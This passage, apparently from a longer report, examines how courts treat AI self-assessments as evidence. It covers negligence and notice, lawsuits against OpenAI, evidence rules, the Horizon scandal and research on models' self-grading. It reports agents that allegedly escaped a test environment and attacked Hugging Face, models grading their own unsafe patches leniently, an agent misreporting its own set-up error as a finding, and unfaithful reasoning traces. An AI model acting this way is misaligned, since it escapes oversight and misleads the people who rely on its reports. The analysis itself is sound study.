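In a negligence case, the entry bears on notice, meaning what the firm knew or should have known about the danger. The firm can truthfully say that none of its employees knew. The law generally treats what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge, but a model is not an employee, and there is no settled rule that a company knows whatever its model writes. The parents do not need such a rule, because a firm can also be negligent about a danger that reasonable care would have uncovered,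 and this warning had been on the firm's server for 17 days.

If the court admitted the entry, the parents would have to show that a reasonable firm would have read the warning and looked into it, but not that the agent was right about the tap. The entry could also matter under strict liability, because California holds a maker strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the maker knew or could have known of it at the time.

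The firm might reply that its agent raises too many false alarms for any one of them to count as notice. But a flag can be informative even when most flags are false. For example, over a million nights, an agent might choose 100 dangerous settings and flag 90 of them, along with 1,000 safe ones. About eleven in twelve flags would be false, but a flag would still raise the chance of danger from one in 10,000 to about one in twelve.

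Hand's test shows why that matters. Suppose resetting a boiler remotely costs $2, and one dangerous setting in 100 leads to a scald with a loss of $50,000. On an ordinary night the expected loss is five cents, so the firm has no reason to spend the $2. After a flag, the expected loss is about $41, so the firm should reset the boiler even though the flag is probably wrong. American courts already accept customers' complaints as evidence of notice, although many customers are mistaken about what went wrong.

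The reply would succeed if flags were no more common on dangerous nights than on safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 1. To prove that, the firm would need to have compared the flags with real temperatures, but it never opened them. It would also have to stop relying on its clean reports as evidence of safety, because if flags are equally likely on safe and dangerous nights, clean reports are too.

A company can consistently distrust its agent's warnings and trust its clean reports if the agent raises false alarms but never misses a real problem. If test results showed this, the company could fairly argue that a single warning meant little. It would still need a reason for not having a cheap second check, such as a sensor on the tap, to tell real warnings from false ones.

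### Automated warnings in the cases against OpenAI

Cases pending in California raise a similar question about notice. The claimants say that OpenAI did too little about machine-written warnings in its records. These warnings are not strictly self-assessments, because they came from OpenAI's safety systems, which were judging users' conversations and accounts.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, they allege that the company's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If those scores were accurate probabilities, at least about 100 of the 181 flags were correct, but the court may need evidence of how often the system's flags were right.

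Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* pleads design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. The flags could support either version of these claims. In negligence, they bear on what OpenAI should have known and done. For the design claim, they suggest that the company already had the means to detect danger and could have made the chatbot respond to it differently.

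OpenAI also relies on the record. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in a court filing that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Even if ChatGPT did write those messages, the court would still have to decide whether they were enough.

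In the other case, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a former partner who was stalking her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports her allegation that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. She also alleges that an employee reviewed the account the next day and restored it. If she proves this, OpenAI cannot say that nobody read the warning, and the dispute will be about whether the employee had a good reason to overrule it, such as having checked and found that it was a false alarm.

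The judge has kept the account blocked, an interim step that does not decide liability. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* reports that Doe had also asked for an order making OpenAI preserve the complete chat logs, and that her lawyers said the company refused.

### Punitive damages

Courts award punitive damages in addition to compensation, to punish the defendant, and require much more than carelessness. In California, the claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct with "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have been personally involved, for instance by authorising the conduct.

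An adverse report that nobody opened would therefore probably not be enough, because nobody consciously disregarded it. That changes if a product director at the boiler firm read the warning and decided to leave the setting alone until the next quarterly update. Since reading the warnings gives the firm knowledge of the problem, but leaving them unread looks negligent, the safest course is to read them and act on them.

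Clean reports help more here than anywhere else in a civil case. A firm that honestly believed a useless check worked was careless but not consciously indifferent. It loses that protection if its own tests had shown that the check missed nearly everything.

The Raines' lawyers have moved their case towards this higher standard. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* reported that the amended complaint accuses OpenAI of "intentional misconduct" instead of "reckless indifference". The family claims that the company relaxed its rules on conversations about self-harm in the months before the death. Evidence of who approved that change and what they knew would matter more on this point than any number of automated flags.

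### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. Many of its allegations would also fit into a negligence or product liability claim, though it does not bring either.

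The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, deliberately tested them without the safeguards it gives its public models, and ran the tests in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the preceding weeks, the company allegedly "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. In a negligence case, a company that ignored a sign knew about the danger, but even one that missed it may be at fault because it should have known. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

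The state also relies on the gap between what OpenAI promised and what it did. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports an allegation that the company never put in place the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. In August, a multistate letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) had made the related criticism that OpenAI failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

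Either side would struggle to argue about missed signs without logs, though the complaint's introduction does not mention them. Event logs could show when the agents first reached the internet, and stored alerts could show whether anyone had a chance to stop them. The state says it has received little of this. OpenAI allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

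OpenAI told CNBC that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. In the same statement, the company complained that the suit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents, alleging deception and recklessness*).

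Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's methods were normal. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. In a negligence case, such common practice would be evidence of reasonable care, but it would not be conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions, two tugs had lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radio receivers, but the court still held the tugs unseaworthy for lack of them, because a working set cost little and would have picked up the storm warnings.

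## Would a court admit a model's statement about its own work?

A US federal court would probably admit a model's self-assessment to prove that the model wrote it. To use it to prove that the work was sound, a company would normally have to show that the model's assessments are reliable. English civil courts admit such material more readily, and the argument there is mostly about how much weight to give it.

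Admissibility is whether a court may consider a piece of evidence, and weight is how much the evidence counts once admitted. In an American jury trial, the judge decides admissibility and the jury decides weight. Regulators, incident investigators and judges in much of continental Europe can usually consider any evidence they like, so they are concerned almost entirely with weight.

Suppose the refused loan applicant sues the bank for discrimination in a US federal court, and the bank offers the log line "Checked for prohibited factors: none used" as proof that no prohibited factor affected the refusal.

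### Why the hearsay rule does not keep it out

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that its content is true. American courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines a statement as a person's assertion, so a log line written by an AI agent falls outside the definition, even though nobody can cross-examine the agent either.

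A federal appeals court applied this reasoning in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Border agents had arrested a man who said he was still on the Mexican side. Prosecutors produced a Google Earth image with a digital tack north of the border, at GPS coordinates one of the agents had recorded. The judges accepted that the tack was a claim about a location, but held that it was not hearsay because the software had made the claim. A tack placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay.

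Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives a more practical reason why the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output: the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

Whether a person or the software produced the statement could matter to the bank. Suppose the bank's developers told the agent to end every refusal with the exact words "Checked for prohibited factors: none used." People would have written that sentence months before the application existed, and the software would only have copied it. The applicant could object that the sentence is the developers' hearsay, and that they knew nothing about her loan. This objection would not apply if the agent worded its own verdict after reading the file. If the developers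 told it to "report whether you checked", it is less clear whether the statement is theirs or the agent's.

### What the bank has to prove instead

The bank must first authenticate the log by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the bank claims. One way to do this for machine output, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result". Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. One of the bank's engineers could easily certify that the software stored the agent's words unaltered.

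Showing that a record accurately copies a model's verdict does not show that the verdict is correct, but the wording of Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the two. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes an October 2025 memo in which the committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its drafts, discussed the criticism that the rule confuses authentication with reliability. The reporter cautioned that abolishing the rule could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence.

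The stricter test is in Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses. The party calling an expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the expert applied them reliably to the case.

Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have commonly looked at whether anyone has tested an expert's method and how often it gives wrong answers. If the bank calls an expert who relies on the agent's verdicts, the judge will examine that reliance. If the bank sends an employee who merely printed the log, Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because the employee offers no expert opinion and the agent is not a witness. Furman gives the example of facial recognition evidence from someone who just "pressed the button" and does not know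 how the system works.

### Roth's argument for testing machines as sources

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote about this gap in *Machine Testimony* (2017). She began by explaining that people distrust human hearsay because the absent speaker may have lied, spoken unclearly, misremembered or misperceived. She argued that machines that report conclusions can mislead in comparable ways, and that a jury cannot tell from the output when this has happened. A designer can build a machine to report falsely, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that recognised an emissions test. An output can be so terse that people misread it. A program can also reach the wrong answer because its assumptions or data are wrong.

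Roth did not want to extend the hearsay rule to machines, because an oath and cross-examination would do little to expose these faults. She proposed checks better suited to them, including access to the program before trial, disclosure of its earlier outputs, reliability requirements, and testimony from the people who designed or operated it. These checks matter when the evidence depends on the machine's own credibility. When an email server merely passes on a message, the evidence depends on the sender's credibility instead.

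The loan file contains both sorts of material. The stored application form repeats what the applicant wrote, whereas the accuracy of "none used" depends on the agent. With the access Roth recommends, the applicant's lawyers could resubmit her form with different details and read the agent's self-assessments for other refusals. If it had written "none used" after plainly discriminatory refusals, they could show the jury those cases.

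Unlike the breath-testing machines in Roth's article, a language model can answer questions, so a lawyer might propose to question the agent. Its answers would be explanations written later, without any memory of the loan. They might show how the agent tends to behave, but not what it did that day.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2023), which Furman now chairs, invited Roth and other law professors to present ideas for amending the rules.

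### When the opponent offers the same log

If a clerk had written the line, the hearsay rule would favour the applicant. A company generally cannot offer its own employee's out-of-court statement as proof that the statement is true, unless an exception applies. The opponent can use the same statement against the company if it concerns the employee's job, because the company has little basis to object that it could not cross-examine its own side.

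This imbalance disappears for text that the agent composed, which helps the bank. The bank can offer the agent's reassuring statement without facing the hearsay objection that the same statement from a clerk would raise. In practice the applicant still has the easier task, because she can often use the log without relying on the truth of what the agent wrote.

| Evidence | Who offers it, and to prove what | Main obstacle |
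|---|---|---|
| "None used" | The bank, to prove that the refusal was fair | Showing that the agent's verdicts are reliable |
| "None used" | The applicant, to prove that the agent wrote this even after discriminatory refusals | Showing that the log is genuine |
| "Ethnic origin affected the refusal" | The applicant, to prove that the bank had a warning | Showing that the log is genuine |
| "Ethnic origin affected the refusal" | The applicant, to prove that it did | Showing that the agent's verdicts are reliable |
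| A manager's report that the bank checked every refusal | The bank, to prove that it did | Hearsay, unless an exception applies |
| The same report | The applicant, to prove what the bank claimed | Showing that the report is genuine |

In the fourth row, the bank could object that its agent judges its own decisions poorly, but that objection would also undercut the agent's clean reports, as with the boiler firm.

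The manager's report might be admitted under the hearsay exception for business records, which covers records a company makes routinely in the course of its work. A judge can still exclude such a record if its source or how it was prepared suggests it is untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad offered a statement its engineer gave two days after a crossing collision. The Supreme Court ruled it inadmissible because the "primary utility" of such reports was "in litigating, not in railroading". The applicant's lawyer could make a similar argument about self-assessments that nobody at the bank reads until a complaint arrives. The argument would probably reduce their weight even if the court admitted them.

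### The attempt to write Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed to close the gap in Rule 702 with a new Rule 707. The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The draft would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

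Many of the objections concerned scope. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the rule would make it harder to use geolocation data and surveillance footage that courts already routinely admit. Others warned that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the text would encourage unreliable evidence, the opposite of its purpose.

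A more basic objection was that the rule was unnecessary. The Department of Justice thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence, and the American Bar Association called the proposal redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. If the Department is right about Rule 702, the bank must prove its agent's reliability with or without Rule 707. That is less certain when an employee presents the printout, and the committee's worry about that case seems justified.

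A former chair of the Florida Bar's Business Law Section, writing in a personal capacity in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), attacked the premise, arguing that AI output is not testimony and expresses no human opinion. That is accurate, but reliability matters just as much. A jury that hears "no prohibited factor affected this decision" needs to know how often such conclusions are wrong, whether an economist or an agent reached them.

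On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee revised the rule instead of advancing it. The new version replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence" and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Proskauer reports that the Standing Committee, which reviews the advisory committee's proposals, took no action at its 3–4 June meeting and sent the rule back for further study.

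The advisory committee met again in Boston on 15 October. Lawyers for Civil Justice, in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, had urged it to consider whether anyone could properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, convincing fakes made with AI. The bank's problem is different because its log line is a genuine record of what the model wrote, though the model's statement may be worthless.

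The meeting could not have put Rule 707 into force because the committee had already agreed that the revised text would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the effort to write AI rules as stalled, with lawyers and judges protesting. Judges therefore have to apply the existing rules.

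### Would the lending log fall under Rule 707?

The revised rule would probably cover "none used" if the bank offered it to prove that the refusal was fair. A clerk who testified, "I read the form and saw no mention of ethnic origin," would be an ordinary witness. A witness who testified that no prohibited factor had influenced a complex credit decision would need expertise, and this is the claim the bank needs "none used" to support. The rule would probably also cover the 0.96 if the bank presented it as the probability that the refusal was sound. It would not cover the event log's entry for the credit-file request, because ordinary software recorded the entry and it contains no judgement.

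According to the note that accompanies the draft, a judge would consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system, and whether the opponent can get access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should in most cases find that the party relying on the result has not proved the system reliable. That party can overcome this by having an expert explain the system's training and show from validation studies that it rarely errs.

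That exception matters a great deal for language models because even their developers find individual outputs hard to explain. The bank would need to know how often "none used" is wrong for loans like this one, and published error rates for other models and tasks would be a poor substitute. An expert with a good validation study could satisfy the judge, but the study would supply most of the proof, as with the boiler firm's thermometer readings.

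### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario's rule-makers are further along. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported in early November that the province's Civil Rules Committee had submitted draft rules to the attorney general, with revised wording due that month. If a party admits that evidence came from AI, a court could require the party to identify the system, its training data, inputs and prompts, and to support its validity and reliability. The priorities include discriminatory bias, which the loan applicant alleges.

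Parties would have no automatic right to see each other's prompts, which may reveal legal strategy and be protected by solicitor-client privilege. The judge would decide whether they get access. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, told Wilbur that a party may keep its prompts private but then risks losing the evidence, because the way someone frames a question can distort the answer. For example, someone could ask an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the worker's lack of productivity. The wording of an agent's instructions matters for the same reason. "Confirm that you used no prohibited factors" can produce a different answer from "List anything in this file that could stand in for ethnic origin."

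The draft presumes that AI-generated material is inadmissible if the party offering it has not disclosed where it came from. The rule is aimed mainly at deepfakes, but the presumption could also apply to a bank that copied the agent's verdicts into a compliance report and let the court think an employee had written them.

### England and the presumption that computers work

The *Civil Evidence Act 1995* abolished the general ban on hearsay in English civil cases. The judge decides how much weight to give a hearsay statement, using circumstances listed in the Act, such as whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent matters. Criminal courts still restrict hearsay, but the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* defines a statement as a representation by a person. If a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the party using the output must prove that the information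 was accurate.

English courts have also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. In criminal cases, however, section 69 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* excluded a computer record unless the party offering it proved that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997 because it considered the requirement burdensome and thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Parliament agreed, and when the repeal took effect in 2000, the presumption replaced the requirement.

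The Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches at about the same time. Horizon recorded sales and calculated how much money each branch should hold. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

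Some of the shortfalls shown by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, did not exist. At a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015, Horizon recorded one £8,000 cash delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch data remotely. Two years later, in *Hamilton v Post Office*, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and disclose the problems properly. Parliament cleared most of the remaining defendants by statute in 2024.

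The presumption was so damaging because a sub-postmaster had to point to some sign that Horizon was faulty, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records. A refused borrower is in much the same position with the bank's agent. In *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021), Paul Marshall and other lawyers and computer scientists proposed that a party relying on computer records should routinely disclose the system's known faults and how those faults are managed.

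Horizon's records were event logs written by ordinary software, so they show that a log isn't trustworthy merely because no model composed it. Horizon's false shortfalls came from malfunctions, but an agent's verdict can be false even when every component runs as designed. A lending agent can, for example, write "none used" about a discriminatory refusal. Properly applied, the presumption should therefore help the bank prove only that its software recorded the agent's words correctly.

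In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested leaving routine material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, outside any reform. The review did not cover civil claims, so a reform on those lines would still let a bank invoke the presumption when sued by someone it had refused a loan. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) describes recommendations on a separate matter, the use of AI to prepare documents such as witness statements and expert evidence.

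## How accurate are models when they assess their own work?

Self-assessments usually carry some information, but models tend to err in their own favour, so a clean report is much weaker evidence than an adverse one. Models do best when a fault is visible in the finished work, like a bug in code. They do worse at explaining why they gave an answer, which is the kind of claim the bank's agent makes when it writes "none used". The published error rates come from word games, code and exam-style questions, so the bank would still have to measure its own agent's error rate.

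### Stated confidence in a word game

To grade a self-assessment, researchers need to know whether the work was good, which usually takes a person's time to find out. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) avoided the need for human grading by using Contexto, an online game that hides a target word and ranks every valid guess by how close its meaning is to the target, which has rank 1. Three fairly small models proposed words over many rounds and stated the probability that each proposal would rank in the top 100. In one round, when the hidden word was "fever", a model gave its proposal a probability of 0.8, but its best word ranked 5,053rd.

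The models wrote 12,249 of these reports, and the game graded 11,976 of them. All three models were badly overconfident in the main experiment.

| Model | Average stated chance of a top-100 word | Actual share in the top 100 | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 |

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of a thousand answers, about 800 of them are right. To calculate the usual measure, expected calibration error, researchers sort the answers into bands by stated probability, find the gap in each band between the average stated probability and the actual success rate, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. Qwen's expected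 calibration error was 0.377, or about 38 percentage points. This equals the difference between its two averages in the table because it was overconfident in every band.

A badly calibrated model can still state higher confidence in its better work, an ability called discrimination. A common measure is the AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Gemma had the worst calibration of the three but the best discrimination, with a median AUROC of 0.72, against 0.66 for Qwen and 0.63 for Ministral.

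The bank could correct poor calibration. If decisions marked 0.96 are right 80% of the time, it can read 0.96 as 0.80. But if the model lacks discrimination, the bank can't fix that by adjusting the scores, because it can't use them to tell which refusals to doubt. Discrimination can depend on how a company uses the model. In the main experiment, a search program kept the best proposals and asked the model to vary them. When Qwen instead guessed one word after another, its AUROC fell to 0.51, although that comparison covered only five target words.

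The factors in the table would not carry over to lending. Most guesses in Contexto fail, which leaves a lot of room for overstatement, whereas an agent that is right 90% of the time cannot overstate its success by more than a factor of 1.11. The share of faulty decisions is a more useful measure for such an agent. If it writes 0.96 beside every decision, it implies that 4% are faulty when 10% are.

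### Going easy on their own actions

A model's verdict on a piece of work can also depend on where the work appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate computer code and other actions in three arrangements:

- in a new conversation, where the user presents the work
- in the same conversation, where the model produced the work in an earlier turn and the user then asks for a rating
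- in a single response, where the model produces the work and rates it straight away.

In one test, the models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) to fix real software problems, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. When the patches appeared in a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC fell to 0.92 if the patch was in an earlier turn and 0.89 if GPT-5 wrote and rated it in one response. In a pair of one working and one failing patch, the failing patch gets the higher rating about 1% of the time at an AUROC of 0.99 and about 11% of the time at 0.89. The ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the leniency was greatest for the patches a check is meant to catch.

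The effect was larger in some security tests. The researchers hid requests for unsafe code in program files, as comments that looked like instructions from the project's maintainers. They kept the patches in which a model had obeyed and asked models whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch was presented as the model's own work. In another test, an AI assistant handled a company's email and could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after taking the same action itself. Large swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

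Models rated insecure patches much more leniently when the patch was in the model's own turn and the model had really written it. In the coding tests, this leniency often disappeared when the researchers put another model's patch in that position. Telling a model that it had written the patch did not cause the leniency. The researchers presented the same patches in new conversations and said that the model had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. Each model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these conditions.

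Even when a prompt states who wrote a patch, the patch is still something the user has submitted for review. But if the model produced the patch earlier in the same conversation, a low rating would contradict what it has just done. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents may distort their judgement in this way, but they did not establish the mechanism. The models must also recognise their own work somehow, since the patch's position in the conversation was often not enough by itself to produce the effect.

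The bank's agent writes "none used" immediately after its decision, in the same conversation, which is close to the arrangement where GPT-5 did worst. The bias also makes the agent's check harder to test. If the bank put 200 discriminatory refusals written by people or by an older model into the agent's conversation and asked for a verdict, the agent might catch nearly all of them and still miss many of its own. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches in the two lenient arrangements, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. A realistic test would have to use refusals that the agent produced.

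These experiments used short, simple tasks and models that are no longer the newest. The results do not show how strong the bias is after hundreds of steps of real work.

### Overrating their own work

Self-preference, in which a model chooses its own output over someone else's, is different from leniency towards its own actions. It can be harmless, because a strong model's output may be better. But stronger models do not seem to judge more fairly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can make it worse. If the bank asked its agent to compare its own refusals with a loan officer's decisions, the agent could favour its refusals whether or not they were right.

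Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the latest round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In an earlier round of the same tests, described in Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the other models could do, rather than as the effect of its own error. An employee who read only that report would have been misled about the other models and would not have learned that the set-up was faulty.

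Epoch found a similar gap between claims and results when it asked agents to invent a new machine-learning technique. Owen and Bye (2026) subtitled their paper on the experiment, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". They report that the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement from a technique that human researchers had published.

### Predicting what would change an answer

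"None used" is a causal claim, implying that the bank would have refused the loan even if the applicant had been of a different ethnic origin. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested whether models can judge claims of this form. They ran a model several times each on a prompt and an edited version, and recorded whether its most common answer changed. Separately, they asked the model whether the edit would change its answer.

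Raw accuracy can be misleading in such a test. If edits change only 5% of a model's answers, the model can score 95% by always predicting no change. The bank would face the same problem if one refusal in twenty were discriminatory, because an agent that always wrote "none used" would be right 95% of the time without checking anything. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of a simple rule that ignores the individual case, such as always giving the most common answer. The resulting skill score has a maximum of 1, and a model that does no better than the rule scores 0. Across nine kinds of question, the best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147.

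Strong models misjudged their own answers in some very simple cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. With a short misleading statement added to the problem, GPT-5.5 gave 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Both models answered no when asked whether the edit would change their answer.

Claude Opus 4.7 also misidentified which part of a prompt determined its answer. The prompt asked how many hours two people would need for a jigsaw puzzle, and told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Opus ignored that instruction and answered 1 in all five trials. When the researchers asked which part of the prompt would most change its answer if removed, Opus chose the instruction it had ignored. The request for an answer in hours mattered most. Without it, Opus usually answered 60, the number of minutes. A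 lending agent could similarly attribute its decision to an unusual remark in an application when the decision was based on the postcode.

The study gives little support to a company that argues its agent can best explain its own behaviour because only the agent has access to its workings. After training on such questions, a Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did. Another pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction, but success seemed to depend at least as much on general ability as on whose behaviour was being predicted. A capable second model, or a person with the test results, may therefore explain a refusal as well as the agent that made it.

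### What users notice about a system's claims

Good ratings from users do not show that a system describes itself accurately. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) built a chatbot companion called Lita and let nine colleagues use it for about a month. Lita had three kinds of long-term memory: facts about each user, observations about each user's habits, and a story of how Lita itself was changing. For the observations and the story, the software was supposed to compare each new entry with older ones, merge any that matched, and raise its confidence in them.

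That step never ran because the software never found a match. It split each entry at its spaces and looked for at least three words in common. Lita's entries were in Japanese, which is normally written without spaces, so the software treated each entry as a single word and no two entries could match. Every confidence value stayed at its starting point of 0.3. The software discarded 296 of its 402 observations about users and lost the largest share for some of the people who talked to Lita most.

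The users could not see any of this. They gave Lita 66.7% for remembering earlier conversations, which depended on the one memory that worked. They gave it 50%, the midpoint of the scale, for understanding their interests, which depended on a memory that had lost most of its contents. Only one of the nine users agreed that Lita was changing through its conversations, so they were not simply being generous. The 50% rating may have been fair, because Lita could still use the observations that survived. With nine anonymous users, the study cannot show what they based their ratings on.

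Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that users can check a system's claims about its visible behaviour or about the users themselves, but not its claims about its internal workings. Users noticed when Lita remembered something, but they couldn't see when it discarded an observation. The developers also missed the fault. In April, one of them checked Lita's description of itself against the stored entries, which looked normal. Four months later, an audit of the source code and event logs revealed that the merging had never happened. Only the record of what the software had done with the entries exposed the fault. A company could make the same mistake by citing customer satisfaction as proof that its agent's checks work.

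### Do reasoning traces state the real causes?

A reasoning trace looks like better evidence of what caused an answer than a verdict does, because the trace comes before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace faithful if its steps affect the answer and it includes all the important causes. The paper reviews other researchers' experiments, mostly on models that are now old, and argues that a trace alone is not enough to explain a decision.

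In one experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with example multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B on a new question even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, they gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

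Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer into the prompt. Models usually adopted it, often when they would otherwise have answered differently. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The rate varies by model and test. In an experiment by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned such hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which had not been trained to reason at length, mentioned them 7% of the time.

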